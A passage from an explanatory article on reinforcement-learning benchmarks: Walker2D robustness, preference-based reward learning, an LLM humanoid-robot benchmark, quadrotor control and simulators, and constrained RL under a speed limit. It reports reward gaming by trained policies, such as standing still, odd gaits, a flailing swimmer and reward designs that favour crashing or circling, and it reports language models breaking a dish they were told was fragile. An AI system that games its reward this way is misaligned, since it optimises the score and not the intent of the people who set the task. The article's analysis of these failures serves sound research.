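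In a test of robustness, the trained walkers were pushed along the direction of travel for half a second, about 62 steps, and scored on how far they got. None of the policies had been trained with pushes. Those trained from varied starts got farthest, which suggests that practice at recovering from odd positions also helps against disturbances the designer did not anticipate.

*Learning to Locomote* (2020) likewise found that a wider range of start states produces more robust policies, but that these policies take longer to learn and reach a lower reward. A benchmark that ranks algorithms by reward from a narrow range of start states therefore favours brittle policies. The ant and the half-cheetah were less sensitive to the choice of start states, probably because they, unlike a two-legged walker, are stable after a fall.

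Pushes are only one kind of disturbance. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, added difficulties such as delays, limited data and partial information to four simulated tasks, including the Control Suite walker. They trained two leading algorithms for 30,000 episodes on each of five seeds. Combining several mild difficulties made performance collapse quickly. Their walker is not Walker2D, but the standard Walker2D task also lacks these difficulties.

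Changes in the body or the ground are harder to judge from Walker2D results. The 2026 experiment with ten walkers of different mass tested them only on masses they had trained on. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a commercial robot from Fauna Robotics that walked well on almost every surface until a high-friction, textured carpet tripped it. The engineers then bought a collection of carpets. An equivalent test for Walker2D would vary foot friction during training, hold some values back, and report falls on those values separately.

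### Gaits that score well but miss the point

Even a robust policy may do something its designer did not want. On the humanoid task, Mania and colleagues found policies that hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirling motion. All of these gaits earned reward, and a reader could not tell them from an ordinary walk by looking at a table of returns.

A policy can also score well by standing still. The humanoid receives 5 points per step for staying up, so a motionless one earns nearly 5,000 points in a full episode. One earlier paper counted the task as learned at 2,500 points. Mania and colleagues objected that reaching such a threshold shows little about locomotion, and used 6,000 instead. Standing still on Walker2D earns only 1,000 points, so it can rarely explain a published score.

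Henderson and colleagues found a subtler case in the swimmer, a simulated chain of segments in a fluid. Its learning curve rose steadily to about 130 points, as if the policy were learning to swim, but videos showed the swimmer curled up and flailing. They recommended that researchers publish videos along with returns. Videos would help with Walker2D too, although a few clips can easily miss a rare fall.

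### Teaching the walker by comparison

One response to a flawed reward is to learn the reward from people. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) did this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, using the walker among eight simulated robotics tasks. The learning algorithm, TRPO, never saw the real reward. Three processes ran side by side:

1. The policy practised, and TRPO adjusted it to earn more of the reward that a second neural network predicted.
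2. A person watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. They could also call it a tie or decline to compare.
3. The second network, the reward predictor, adjusted its predictions to agree with the choices so far.

The link between choices and rewards is a formula much like the one behind chess ratings. If the predicted rewards in clips A and B add up to R_A and R_B, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

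P(A preferred) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Equal totals give 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. Because people sometimes press the wrong button, the method also included a 10 per cent chance that an answer was random.

The raters were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of each task. They typically took three to five seconds per comparison, so the 700 comparisons for each robotics task took between 35 minutes and an hour. Most of the robotics tasks and Atari games in the study could be learned from between 15 minutes and five hours of feedback. On some tasks, policies trained on human choices outperformed policies trained on the official reward, possibly because people gave credit for partial progress that the official reward ignored.

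The same method can teach behaviour for which nobody has written a reward. Christiano and colleagues taught the hopper to do backflips with 900 comparisons in less than an hour. Later, *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) let people compare groups of movements at once, so each decision produced several preferences. A user taught the walker to do the splits with 616 preferences in 40 minutes, and the hopper to do a double backflip with 1,032 preferences in 34 minutes. In the standard task, doing the splits would probably end the episode within a second, because the walker's torso would drop below the height limit.

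Learning a reward from human comparisons still leaves a gap between reward and intent, because the policy optimises a network's prediction of what people want. Christiano and colleagues had to keep collecting comparisons while the policy trained so that it could not exploit errors in those predictions. Short clips also limit what a person can judge, since two seconds are enough to see whether a walker is hopping or striding, but not whether it falls once in every fifty episodes.

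### What the benchmark is still good for

Walker2D is still useful. It takes little compute to run and almost every laboratory has used it, so its critics could repeat experiments many times and compare their results with published scores. It also helps expose faults. Because so many methods succeed on Walker2D, a failure is more informative than a success. The simplest policy gradient method scored 1,665 in OmniSafe and 374 in Tianshou, and a gap that large is a reason to look for a bug or a badly chosen setting.

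*Can we hop in general?* distinguishes a benchmark, which tests a method for producing policies, from a simulator of a particular robot, which tests the policy itself. Defenders of Walker2D can use this distinction to argue that a brittle policy does little harm when the aim is to compare algorithms, since nobody intends to use the policy. The argument is much weaker for safety research, where the claim is usually about how the finished policy behaves.

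Harder tests include the three-dimensional ant and humanoid in the same library, and one recent test requires much more than walking. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. The models had to write code for ten tasks, such as playing a melody on a toy piano, carrying a box to a shelf and loading a dishwasher. They had five practice episodes per task, then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, keeping only the notes and code they had written.

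OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. In every navigation episode, every model walked the robot to its goal without disturbing a package. Handling objects was much harder, and only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack across 90 attempts. Because the test scenes differ from the practice scenes, the scores measure how well a model handles new scenes, which a standard Walker2D score does not.

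Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that a separate controller keeps the robot balanced, so the benchmark largely skips the problem that Walker2D poses. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that, in tests of earlier models, language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves and could not control humanoids without a pretrained policy. A robot still needs a policy trained to balance and walk, even if a language model decides where it should go.

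Newer benchmarks share some of the old weaknesses. Understanding Robots looked at RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated manipulation tasks on which GPT-6 Astra briefly held first place. Astra did very well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, but struggled with precise movements, so a few more precision tasks could have put another model first.

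A high success rate on these tests does not show that a model is careful either. In a separate experiment, Artificial Analysis told the nine models that a dish was fragile, and Laurente-Ticong reports that seven of them, including GPT-6.2 Astra, broke it at least once.

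## The simulated quadrotor: dynamics, control inputs and tasks

A quadrotor in free flight touches nothing, so a simulator can compute its motion from a few smooth equations, without the abrupt foot contacts that complicate walking. It is still hard to control because it has more degrees of freedom than motors. Researchers have built many quadrotor tasks and simulators, but none has become a standard benchmark like Walker2D.

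### One thrust and three torques from four rotors

A spinning rotor pushes air down, and the air pushes the drone up with a force called thrust. Air resistance on the blades also twists the drone's body in the direction opposite to the rotor's spin. Both effects grow with the square of the rotor's speed, so a rotor that spins 10 per cent faster gives 21 per cent more thrust and twist. Two rotors spin clockwise and two anticlockwise, so at equal speeds their twists cancel.

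By changing the four speeds, a controller can set four quantities:

- Speeding up all the rotors increases the total thrust.
- Running the rotors on one side faster than those on the other makes the drone roll, or tip sideways.
- Running the back rotors faster than the front ones makes it pitch, or tip forwards.
- Running the clockwise pair faster than the anticlockwise pair makes it yaw, or turn on the spot.

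For a drone whose arms form an X, Tayal (2026), in *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym*, uses equations equivalent to

T = F₀ + F₁ + F₂ + F₃

τ_roll = (L/√2) (F₀ + F₁ − F₂ − F₃)

τ_pitch = (L/√2) (−F₀ + F₁ + F₂ − F₃)

τ_yaw = c (F₀ − F₁ + F₂ − F₃)

Here F₀ to F₃ are the thrusts of the rotors in order around the drone, T is the total thrust, each τ is a torque, L is the length of an arm, and c is the ratio of a rotor's twist to its thrust. The equations have exactly one solution for the four rotor thrusts, so a controller can choose a total thrust and three torques, then calculate the rotor speeds that produce them, as long as no motor reaches its limit. Yaw is usually the weakest of the three rotations. *A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) simulates a 0.75 kg drone on which the same difference in thrust gives about eight times as much roll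 torque as yaw torque.

Like the walker, the quadrotor is underactuated, because it has six degrees of freedom (movement along three axes and rotation about three) but only four rotors. The rotors all push in the same direction relative to the body, so no combination of rotor speeds moves a level drone sideways. The drone has to tilt to point part of its thrust sideways, and it has to tilt the other way to brake.

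### The equations in three, two and one dimensions

In three dimensions, the standard equations are

ṗ = v

m v̇ = T R e₃ − m g e₃ + f

Ṙ = R [ω]×

J ω̇ = τ − ω × (J ω)

A dot means a rate of change. The position p and velocity v are relative to the ground, m is the drone's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s², and f is air resistance. The attitude R is a matrix that converts directions relative to the drone into directions relative to the ground. The unit vector e₃ is (0, 0, 1), so R e₃ is the direction in which the rotors push. The body rates ω are the speeds of rotation about the drone's three axes, and [ω]× is the matrix form of the cross product with ω. The moment of inertia J measures how strongly the body resists changes in its rotation, and τ contains the three torques. The last term of the fourth equation accounts for the effect that rotations about different axes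 have on one another.

Real motors also take time to change speed. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza (2022), in *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight*, add an equation in which each rotor speed Ω approaches the commanded speed at a rate proportional to the remaining gap:

Ω̇ = (Ω_cmd − Ω) / k

After k seconds, the motor has closed about 63 per cent of the gap. The full state has 17 numbers, including four rotor speeds and four numbers for the attitude.

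Now suppose the drone moves only in a vertical plane and pitches by an angle θ. The direction R e₃ becomes (sin θ, 0, cos θ), and the term that couples the rotations vanishes because only one rotation remains. Without air resistance, this leaves

m ẍ = (T₁ + T₂) sin θ

m z̈ = (T₁ + T₂) cos θ − m g

I θ̈ = (T₂ − T₁) d

where x is the horizontal position, z is the height, T₁ and T₂ are the thrusts of the two rotor pairs, d is the horizontal distance from the drone's centre to each pair, and I is the moment of inertia for pitching. If the drone also stays level, only height remains:

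m z̈ = T − m g

Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) use these 2D and 1D versions in *safe-control-gym*, a benchmark for controllers that must keep the state and input within limits.

The 1D drone is easy to control because thrust directly changes its vertical acceleration. In the 2D version, a difference between T₁ and T₂ changes the pitch rate and, through it, the pitch. The pitch changes the horizontal acceleration, which changes the velocity and then the position. If a policy reacts only when the drone is close to a wall, the drone may not have time to reverse its tilt.

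### Holding height at a 30-degree tilt

To hold its height, the upward component of a tilted drone's thrust must equal its weight, so T cos θ = m g. At a tilt of 30 degrees, cos θ is 0.866, so the thrust must be 1/0.866 = 1.155 times the drone's weight, or about 15 per cent more than in a level hover. Because thrust grows with the square of rotor speed, the rotors need to spin only about 7.5 per cent faster.

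The sideways component is T sin θ. Dividing by the mass gives an acceleration of g tan θ = 9.81 × 0.577, or about 5.7 m/s². Starting from rest and ignoring drag, the drone moves 2.8 metres sideways in the first second. If the controller tilts the drone but leaves the thrust at its hovering value, the drone accelerates downward at 1.3 m/s² and loses about 66 centimetres of height in that second.

Motor power limits how far a drone can tilt without sinking. Tayal lists a maximum thrust of 2.25 times the weight for the Crazyflie, a palm-sized research drone, and 4 times the weight for a racing drone. They can therefore hold their height at tilts of up to about 64 and 76 degrees, respectively. Flying at these limits leaves no spare thrust for correcting an error.

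### Commands at different levels

Kaufmann and colleagues compared policies that send three kinds of commands:

- **Individual rotor thrusts.** The policy controls each motor and has to keep the drone stable by itself.
- **Total thrust and body rates.** The policy chooses how hard to push and how fast to rotate. A simple controller reads the gyroscope and adjusts the motors to match.
- **Velocity and yaw rate.** The policy chooses where to go and how fast to turn. Conventional controllers handle the tilting and stabilising.

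They trained ten policies of each kind with PPO for 50 million steps each, using the same observations and network design. They tested the policies in a simulator that matched training, then in one with more detailed aerodynamics and a 20-millisecond delay. For comparison, they ran MPC controllers, which plan ahead with a model of the drone. The table gives average position errors in centimetres for hovering and for the fastest racing path, which reaches 14 m/s.

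| Controller and command | Hover, matching | Race, matching | Hover, altered | Race, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, rotor thrusts | 1.0 | 9.2 | 11.3 | Crash |
| Policy, thrust and body rates | 0.6 | 12.3 | 0.6 | 14.9 |
| Policy, velocity | 7.0 | 197.9 | 6.7 | 176.7 |
| MPC, rotor thrusts | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | Crash |
| MPC, thrust and body rates | 0.2 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 7.5 |

"Crash" means that at least one policy crashed. The policies tested in the altered simulator were different from those in the matching test because they had been trained with randomised mass, drag and other properties. Direct motor control was still clearly the least robust to the change. MPC with rotor thrusts also crashed, so the problem was not specific to learning.

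Velocity commands were robust but inaccurate on fast paths, because they do not reflect what the drone can physically do at a given moment. Thrust with body rates was the best compromise. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) chose it for the same reason in *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy for Quadrotor Control?*

Direct control of the motors can work if the policy has the right information. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Quadcopter Controller*, Do, Xuan-Mung and Hong (2024) trained a policy to output four motor speeds for a Crazyflie. The motors respond slowly, and a command may affect the drone's motion only 5 to 25 control steps later, so the policy observes its last 32 commands as well as the drone's state. It later flew a circle on real hardware.

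The command level also affects how to interpret a safety result. A policy that sends velocity commands relies on another controller to keep the drone upright, so a low crash rate is partly due to that controller.

### Hovering and following a path

In a hovering task, the drone has to reach a point and stay there. *Learning to Fly* (Panerati, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) uses one of the simplest rewards, which penalises the squared distance to a point one metre above the ground. Others are much more elaborate, such as the reward in *AirGym* (2025), which has eight terms covering position, smooth commands, effort, throttle, level flight, spin, heading and direction of travel.

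A drone can learn to crash if its reward is always negative, because crashing ends the episode and stops the penalties. Do and colleagues avoid this by giving 2 points for each step the drone stays in the air. They subtract 2.5 times the squared distance from the target, so a level, nearly still drone earns a positive reward when it is within about 90 centimetres of the target.

Tayal's hovering task instead subtracts 100 points for a crash. An episode lasts up to 10 seconds and ends early if the drone goes below the ground, climbs above 3 metres or tilts more than 90 degrees. A drone that hovers motionless one metre too high loses 1 point per step, or 480 points over a full episode at 48 steps per second, the rate in the package's examples. A policy that cannot get closer to the target height than that would earn a higher return by crashing immediately.

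Kaufmann and colleagues subtract 500 points for a crash and 0.1 per step for being one metre off the path. At their 50 steps per second, the crash penalty equals the penalty for flying one metre off course for 100 seconds, compared with about two seconds in Tayal's task. The two rewards would therefore give policies very different incentives to avoid the ground.

The task also depends on the drone's starting state. Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) point out in *Leveling the Playing Field* that starting at the target point and holding a hover is a different task from recovering after a large disturbance and then hovering. In an early recovery test, *Control of a Quadrotor with Reinforcement Learning* (2017) started drones in random orientations, including upside down. The learned policy hit the ground in 4 per cent of 100 runs, compared with 71 per cent for a linear MPC controller, though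 some of the starts were impossible to recover from.

In path tracking, the target moves. Chen and colleagues use a figure-eight that takes 15, 5.5 or 3.5 seconds per lap, with top speeds from 0.6 to 2.5 m/s. They also use pentagrams and zigzags with corners too sharp for any drone to follow exactly. The policy receives the next ten points on the path, spaced 0.05 seconds apart, so the drone can start turning before it reaches a corner.

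### Gates, obstacles and racing

Gate tasks require the drone to pass through openings in a set order, and racing tasks also reward speed. Obstacle tasks place objects between the start and the goal, and the policy may have to detect them with a depth camera.

These tasks often need a bonus for success, because a drone can get closer to a gate without passing through it. In *VisFly-Lab* (2026), the racing bonus stops the drone from just hovering near a gate. In the suite's landing task, the drone crashes if it touches down too fast. A continuous reward trains it to slow down, and the bonus only marks that it has landed.

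The reward in Tayal's racing task may favour flying fast over passing gates. The drone has 30 seconds to complete two laps of six gates. It earns 20 points per gate plus a speed bonus of twice its velocity in m/s, minus a small penalty for distance from the next gate. If the speed bonus applies at every step, as the formula suggests, a drone circling at 3 m/s for the full 30 seconds would collect about 8,600 points in speed bonuses at 48 steps per second, compared with 240 points for passing all 12 gates.

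*E2E-Fly* (2026) notes that designing quadrotor rewards still depends heavily on trial and error and expert judgement. *DiffAero* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator that can calculate how a small change in a command would change the reward. Algorithms that learn from these calculations need a smooth reward, and for racing, the researchers could not find one that guided the drone through the gates.

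### Simulators from 2021 to 2026

Panerati and colleagues released gym-pybullet-drones in 2021 with the same programming interface as OpenAI Gym. The simulator uses the general-purpose Bullet physics engine and can add three aerodynamic effects. Drag slows the drone, ground effect increases thrust close to the floor, and downwash pushes down a drone that flies beneath another. The simulator ran one drone at over 15 times real-time speed on a laptop.

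Later simulators run thousands of drones in parallel on a graphics processor. For example, *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses NVIDIA's Isaac Lab to run 8,192 drones at once. The simulator updates the physics 500 times per simulated second, and the policy acts 50 times. Running one five-second episode on every drone gives about two million policy steps, twice as many as PPO had in the 2026 Walker2D comparison.

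The fastest drone simulators use their own flight equations instead of a general physics engine. *Crazyflow* (Schuck, Rath and colleagues, 2026) reports about 900 million physics steps per second on a consumer graphics card. At 500 steps per simulated second, that would be about three weeks of simulated flight per second of real time. According to *UWB Meets Crazyflow* (2026), part of the speed comes from simulating only free flight, which avoids the slow solver step of general-purpose simulators. RotorPy is slower but models aerodynamics in more detail than many other simulators, and *TACO* (2025) describes a version rewritten to simulate many drones at once.

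| Simulator | Reported speed | Aerodynamics and main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| gym-pybullet-drones (2021) | Over 15 times real speed for one drone | Optional drag, ground effect and downwash; motors respond almost instantly |
| RotorPy, parallel version (2025) | Up to 17,000 frames per second on an ordinary processor | Detailed aerodynamics, motor delay and motor limits |
| DiffAero (2025) | 3.4 million steps per second | Simple drag in some models; the simplest treat the drone as a point |
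| Crazyflow (2026) | About 900 million steps per second | Detailed motor and rotor effects; free flight only |
| MuJoCo-Drones-Gym (2026) | Thousands of drones in parallel; no rate given | Optional drag, ground effect, downwash and wind; the graphics-processor version omits aerodynamics |

The speeds were measured on different machines and workloads, so they give only a rough ranking. The omitted effects matter more for safety, because a simulator without ground effect is a poor test of landing, and one without downwash is a poor test of drones that cross above one another. Even a simulator that includes an effect may simplify it. Panerati and colleagues modelled downwash as a single force on the lower drone's centre, and found that this did not fully reproduce how a real drone pitched in another's wake.

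Crazyflow is faster than gym-pybullet-drones and also matched real flight more closely in a test by Schuck and colleagues. They ran the same controller in both simulators and on a real Crazyflie, and measured the gap between the simulated and real flights. On a fast circle, the gap was 6 centimetres for Crazyflow and 12 for gym-pybullet-drones. On a slower circle, the gaps were about 2 and 5 centimetres, so errors in the physics matter more at higher speeds.

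### Why quadrotor scores are not comparable

The name "Walker2d-v5" specifies a body, a reward, a start state and a time limit, but "quadrotor" doesn't specify any of these. Kaufmann and colleagues simulate a 768-gram drone, while the Crazyflie weighs 27 grams in Tayal's work and 33 grams in the work of Do and colleagues. The policies also send different commands and follow different paths. Zhang, Tao and colleagues describe evaluation as fragmented across tasks, simulators and implementations, and released their test suite partly to address this.

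A position error in centimetres is easier to interpret than a return, but researchers calculate it in different ways. Do and colleagues report an error of 0.18 metres after dividing the squared distance by three, the number of axes, which corresponds to a straight-line distance of about 0.31 metres. Success rates depend on an equally arbitrary threshold. Zhang, Tao and colleagues count a flight as a failure only if the drone strays more than five metres from its path, a threshold too loose to be useful indoors.

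Comparisons with conventional controllers can also be unfair. Kunapuli and colleagues found that earlier studies often trained the learned policy for the exact task but left the conventional controller with general settings, or did not give it the upcoming part of the path. The comparison by Do and colleagues has this weakness because their standard PID controller used default settings. Its error was 0.68 metres, against 0.18 metres for the learned policy.

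A geometric controller calculates thrust and torques directly from the errors in position and attitude. When Kunapuli and colleagues tuned one on the same reward as the learned policy and gave both the same information about the path, the difference between them became much smaller. The learned policy recovered faster from an initial disturbance, while the geometric controller settled closer to the path.

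### How flying differs from walking as a test

In the tests by Zhang, Tao and colleagues, all six conventional controllers and the one learned controller completed every flight without disturbances. Their average position errors ranged from 3.0 to 7.4 centimetres, with the learned controller in the middle at 4.6. Learning to fly is therefore a weak result unless the policy also does something that conventional control cannot. A heavy, off-centre load is a better test. As the load's mass increased to twice the drone's, the basic geometric controller got much worse, while the learned controller and a conventional controller that adapts in flight kept high success rates.

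Walker2D papers mostly compare learning algorithms. Walker2D simulators must approximate contact with the ground, and Panerati and colleagues warn that smoothing these contacts can produce gaits that do not transfer easily to physical robots. A drone in free flight avoids this problem, but landing and collisions involve contact too.

Known equations also make some safety limits easy to calculate. A Crazyflie's full thrust is 2.25 times its weight, so when level it can accelerate upwards at 1.25 g. If it is falling at 5 m/s, it needs at least 5² / (2 × 1.25 × 9.81), or about 1.0 metre, to stop, and slightly more once motor delay is included. Below that height, no policy can prevent it from hitting the ground. Walker2D has no such simple formula, because whether a stumbling walker can recover depends on when and where its feet next land.

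## Walking under a speed limit

SafetyWalker2dVelocity-v1 is the Walker2D task with a speed limit. The body, commands and reward are the same, so the walker still gets more reward the faster it moves. The simulator also returns a cost of 1 for every step on which the walker travels faster than 2.3415 m/s, forwards or backwards, and 0 otherwise. Researchers usually set the cost limit at 25 per episode, which allows the walker an average of 0.2 seconds above the speed limit in each eight-second episode.

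Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity*, the reference page for this task and five similar ones, explains how the developers chose the speed limit. They trained each robot with PPO for a million steps without a limit, measured its top speed and set the limit at half of that. The same rule gives limits of 0.74 m/s for the one-legged hopper and 2.62 m/s for the four-legged ant.

### An earlier speed limit

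One of the earliest speed limits for Walker2D appeared in a paper by Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, which introduced an algorithm called FOCOPS. They also based the limit on half of what PPO reached after a million steps. However, their cost was the speed itself, not a count of steps above a threshold:

|v₀| + 0.99 |v₁| + 0.99² |v₂| + … ≤ 81.89

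where v₀, v₁ and so on are the speeds at successive steps. Multiplying later terms by ever smaller factors is called discounting. Here it gives the first 100 steps, or 0.8 seconds, 63 per cent of the total weight, so the limit mainly restricts how fast the walker sets off.

The published scores are consistent with this. FOCOPS averaged a return of 2,486 and a cost of 81.3. Even without a fall, that return requires an average speed of about 1.5 m/s, and walking steadily at that speed would have produced a cost of about 149. The walkers must have started slowly and sped up once speed added little to the cost. In the newer task, a violation late in the episode adds as much to the reported cost as an early one.

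### The highest return the limit allows

A walker that moves at exactly 2.3415 m/s for all 1,000 steps earns 3.3415 points per step, or about 3,341 in total, before an effort penalty of at most 6 points.

The 25 permitted violations add little to this, even if a policy uses them all to sprint through one episode in forty. If it earned 6,240 points in that episode, PPO's average without a speed limit after ten million steps, its average return would rise by about 72 points, to a maximum of about 3,400.

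A real walker will usually earn slightly less than 3,341 because it starts almost at rest and its torso speeds up and slows down within each stride. Its average speed has to be below the limit for the fastest part of the stride to stay under it.

### Raising the penalty until the walker slows down

The Lagrangian method looks for a penalty that makes speeding unprofitable. The penalty's weight, λ, is called the multiplier. Training repeats three steps:

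1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and calculate its average cost, J_C.
2. Raise λ if J_C is above the cost limit b, and lower it if J_C is below.
3. Adjust the policy with an ordinary algorithm such as PPO or TRPO to increase the return minus λ times the cost.

The update in step 2 is

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C − b))

where η is a small step size. The multiplier never goes below zero, because a negative value would reward violations.

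Suppose η is 0.001, λ starts at 0, and the policy sprints at 5.2 m/s with a cost of 903. Each update then adds 0.878 to λ. Sprinting earns about 2.9 more points per step than walking at the limit, so the penalty first outweighs the gain at the fourth update, when λ reaches 3.5. If the walker then stops speeding altogether, λ falls by only 0.025 per update. After 25 updates, λ drops below 2.9 and the gain from sprinting again exceeds the penalty.

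A neural network changes too gradually to switch between gaits like this, but the example shows why the cost tends to swing around the limit. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) attributes these swings to the delay in the multiplier λ. The policy is unsafe while λ is too small and overcautious once λ has grown too large.

Because of the delay, the method also doesn't keep the robot safe while it learns. In *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019) point out that the final policy may be safe if training converges, but the current λ can lead to an unsafe policy at any point before then.

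Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, argue that the Lagrangian method reacts only after a violation and applies no penalty as the policy approaches the limit. This is true while λ is zero, but once earlier violations have raised λ, the policy is penalized for every violating step, even when its average cost is within the limit.

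Their alternative is a penalty that grows before the policy reaches the limit. Inside the limit, its main part is

−(1/τ) log(b − J_C)

where τ sets its strength. With τ = 1 and a limit of 25, one more violating step per episode subtracts about 0.05 points when the average cost is 5, about 0.2 points when it is 20, and about 1 point when it is 24.

### Reacting to the latest cost and its trend

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed a different remedy for the delay in 2020. They borrowed the PID controller, a standard device in engineering that keeps a quantity such as temperature near a target. In its basic form, it sets the multiplier to

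λ = max(0, K_P e + K_I Σe + K_D Δe)

where e is the latest excess cost, J_C − b, Σe is the running total of past excesses, and Δe is the change since the previous update. The three constants K set how strongly each term counts. The ordinary Lagrangian method uses only the running total.

If the average cost rises from 10 to 20 with a limit of 25, the ordinary method keeps lowering λ because the cost is still within the limit. The PID version also responds to the increase, and with a large enough K_D it raises λ before the policy breaks the limit. However, the designer then has to choose three constants instead of one step size.

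Ji and colleagues found that PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier spent less of its training far above the cost limit than PPO with the ordinary Lagrangian method, and achieved similar returns across their tasks. The table below shows less favourable results for the walker.

### Checking the cost at every update

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam, Held, Tamar and Abbeel introduced in 2017, has no multiplier that carries over from one update to the next. At each update it looks for the best new policy π that is close to the current policy π_k and is predicted to meet the cost limit:

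maximise E[A_R]

subject to J_C(π_k) + E[A_C] / (1 − γ) ≤ b

and D(π, π_k) ≤ δ

The advantage A_R estimates how much more return a command will yield than the current policy's average command in the same state. A_C is the same quantity for cost. Both expectations (E) average over the states the current policy visits and the commands the new policy would choose there. D measures how much the two policies' choices differ, δ is the largest difference allowed, and γ is the discount factor.

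The first constraint predicts the new policy's cost from data that the old policy collected. The second keeps the policies similar enough for that prediction to be useful. Solving the problem exactly is impractical for a neural network, so CPO works with approximations:

1. Collect episodes with the current policy and estimate the two advantages.
2. Replace the objective and the cost with straight-line approximations, and D with a quadratic one.
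3. Solve this simpler problem for a change to the network's weights.
4. Shrink the change if it violates the original constraints on the collected data.
5. If no permitted change meets the cost limit, make one that only reduces cost.

Zhang and colleagues explain that errors can come from the limited sample of episodes, the approximations in step 2, and an indirect calculation that replaces the inversion of a very large matrix. Because of these errors, the updates can break the limit, and the recovery steps do not always work well.

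CPO does have a theoretical guarantee, but it is loose. If the current policy meets the limit, the exact solution's cost is at most

b + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state, ignoring its sign. With the settings that Zhang and colleagues used, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the second term is about 1,400 ε. A discounted total of zeros and ones can never exceed 100 at this γ, so the guarantee excludes nothing unless ε is below about 0.07.

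FOCOPS starts from the same problem but avoids the matrix calculation. It first writes down the ideal new policy, in which the probability of each command a in state s is proportional to

π_k(a|s) × exp((A_R − λ A_C) / T)

In the ideal policy, commands with higher expected return become more likely, and those with higher expected cost become less likely. The temperature T controls how much these probabilities change. FOCOPS then trains the network to match this policy and updates λ as in the Lagrangian method.

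### Results after ten million steps

OmniSafe reports the following averages and spreads for the walker, with a cost limit of 25. The last column compares each return with the 3,341 points earned by walking exactly at the speed limit.

| Method | Return | Cost | Share of 3,341 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring the limit | 6,240 ± 880 | 903 ± 101 | – |
| TRPO, Lagrangian | 3,207 ± 8 | 15.0 ± 9.3 | 96% |
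| PPO, Simmer | 3,188 ± 33 | 17.1 ± 0.5 | 95% |
| FOCOPS | 3,117 ± 54 | 8.8 ± 12.4 | 93% |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 2,982 ± 682 | 13.5 ± 14.6 | 89% |
| TRPO, PID | 2,708 ± 981 | 9.6 ± 8.9 | 81% |
| PPO, PID | 2,183 ± 1,301 | 14.1 ± 10.3 | 65% |
| CPO | 2,075 ± 962 | 21.9 ± 9.4 | 62% |

Simmer lets the policy observe how much of its cost allowance is left, and adjusts that allowance during training.

All seven constrained methods meet the cost limit on average, and a better algorithm could improve on the top three by only about 200 points of return. The weaker methods have lower returns that vary greatly between runs, which suggests that some runs learned a good gait and others did not.

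Like plain Walker2D scores, these returns do not show how often the walkers fell. CPO's 2,075 points could come from a walker that moves at about 1.1 m/s for the full episode or from one that walks at 2.2 m/s and falls after 5.2 seconds, and both can have zero cost.

PID control lowered the average return of both PPO and TRPO. It reduced TRPO's cost, but that cost was already well within the limit. The main expected benefit of PID control is steadier training, which final results cannot measure.

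Ji and colleagues found that the constrained methods earned between 27 and 51 per cent of PPO's return on the walker's speed-limit task. They describe the differences in return between safe-learning methods on the speed-limit tasks as "negligible", which fits the best methods on the walker but not all of them. In their table, TRPO with the Lagrangian method had a cost 2.38 times the limit on the humanoid, although they write that every safe-learning method kept its average cost within the limit on these tasks.

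They also report that, on the speed-limit tasks, PPO with the Lagrangian method reduced cost by 98 per cent while losing only 45 per cent of the return. On the walker, any policy that meets the cost limit must score at least 45 per cent below PPO's 6,240 points, so a loss of that size reflects the developers' choice of threshold more than the algorithm.

An algorithm's settings can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. In the 2020 experiments, FOCOPS at its best temperature earned 87 per cent of the return of PPO without a limit, compared with 77 per cent for PPO with the Lagrangian method. At other temperatures, FOCOPS earned as little as 43 per cent. Its cost stayed at or below half of PPO's at every temperature, so a poor setting lowered the return without breaking the speed limit. For the walker, Zhang and colleagues' claim that FOCOPS is largely insensitive to its settings therefore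 holds only for cost.

### Newer methods

In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) tested six versions of SAC and TD3, algorithms that reuse stored experience. They trained each version with five seeds and ran 30 test episodes. WCSAC is a version of SAC that accounts for the worst outcomes.

| Method | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SL-SAC, the new algorithm | 3,004 | 5.1 |
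| TD3, Lagrangian | 2,873 | 23.6 |
| TD3, PID | 2,861 | 13.9 |
| WCSAC | 2,705 | 29.1 |
| SAC, Lagrangian | 2,582 | 28.2 |
| SAC, PID | 1,872 | 25.5 |

Three of the five older methods exceeded the cost limit on average. The effect of PID control on the walker depended heavily on the algorithm. It reduced TD3's violations by about 40 per cent at almost the same return, but it lowered SAC's return by more than a quarter and still left the average cost slightly above the limit.

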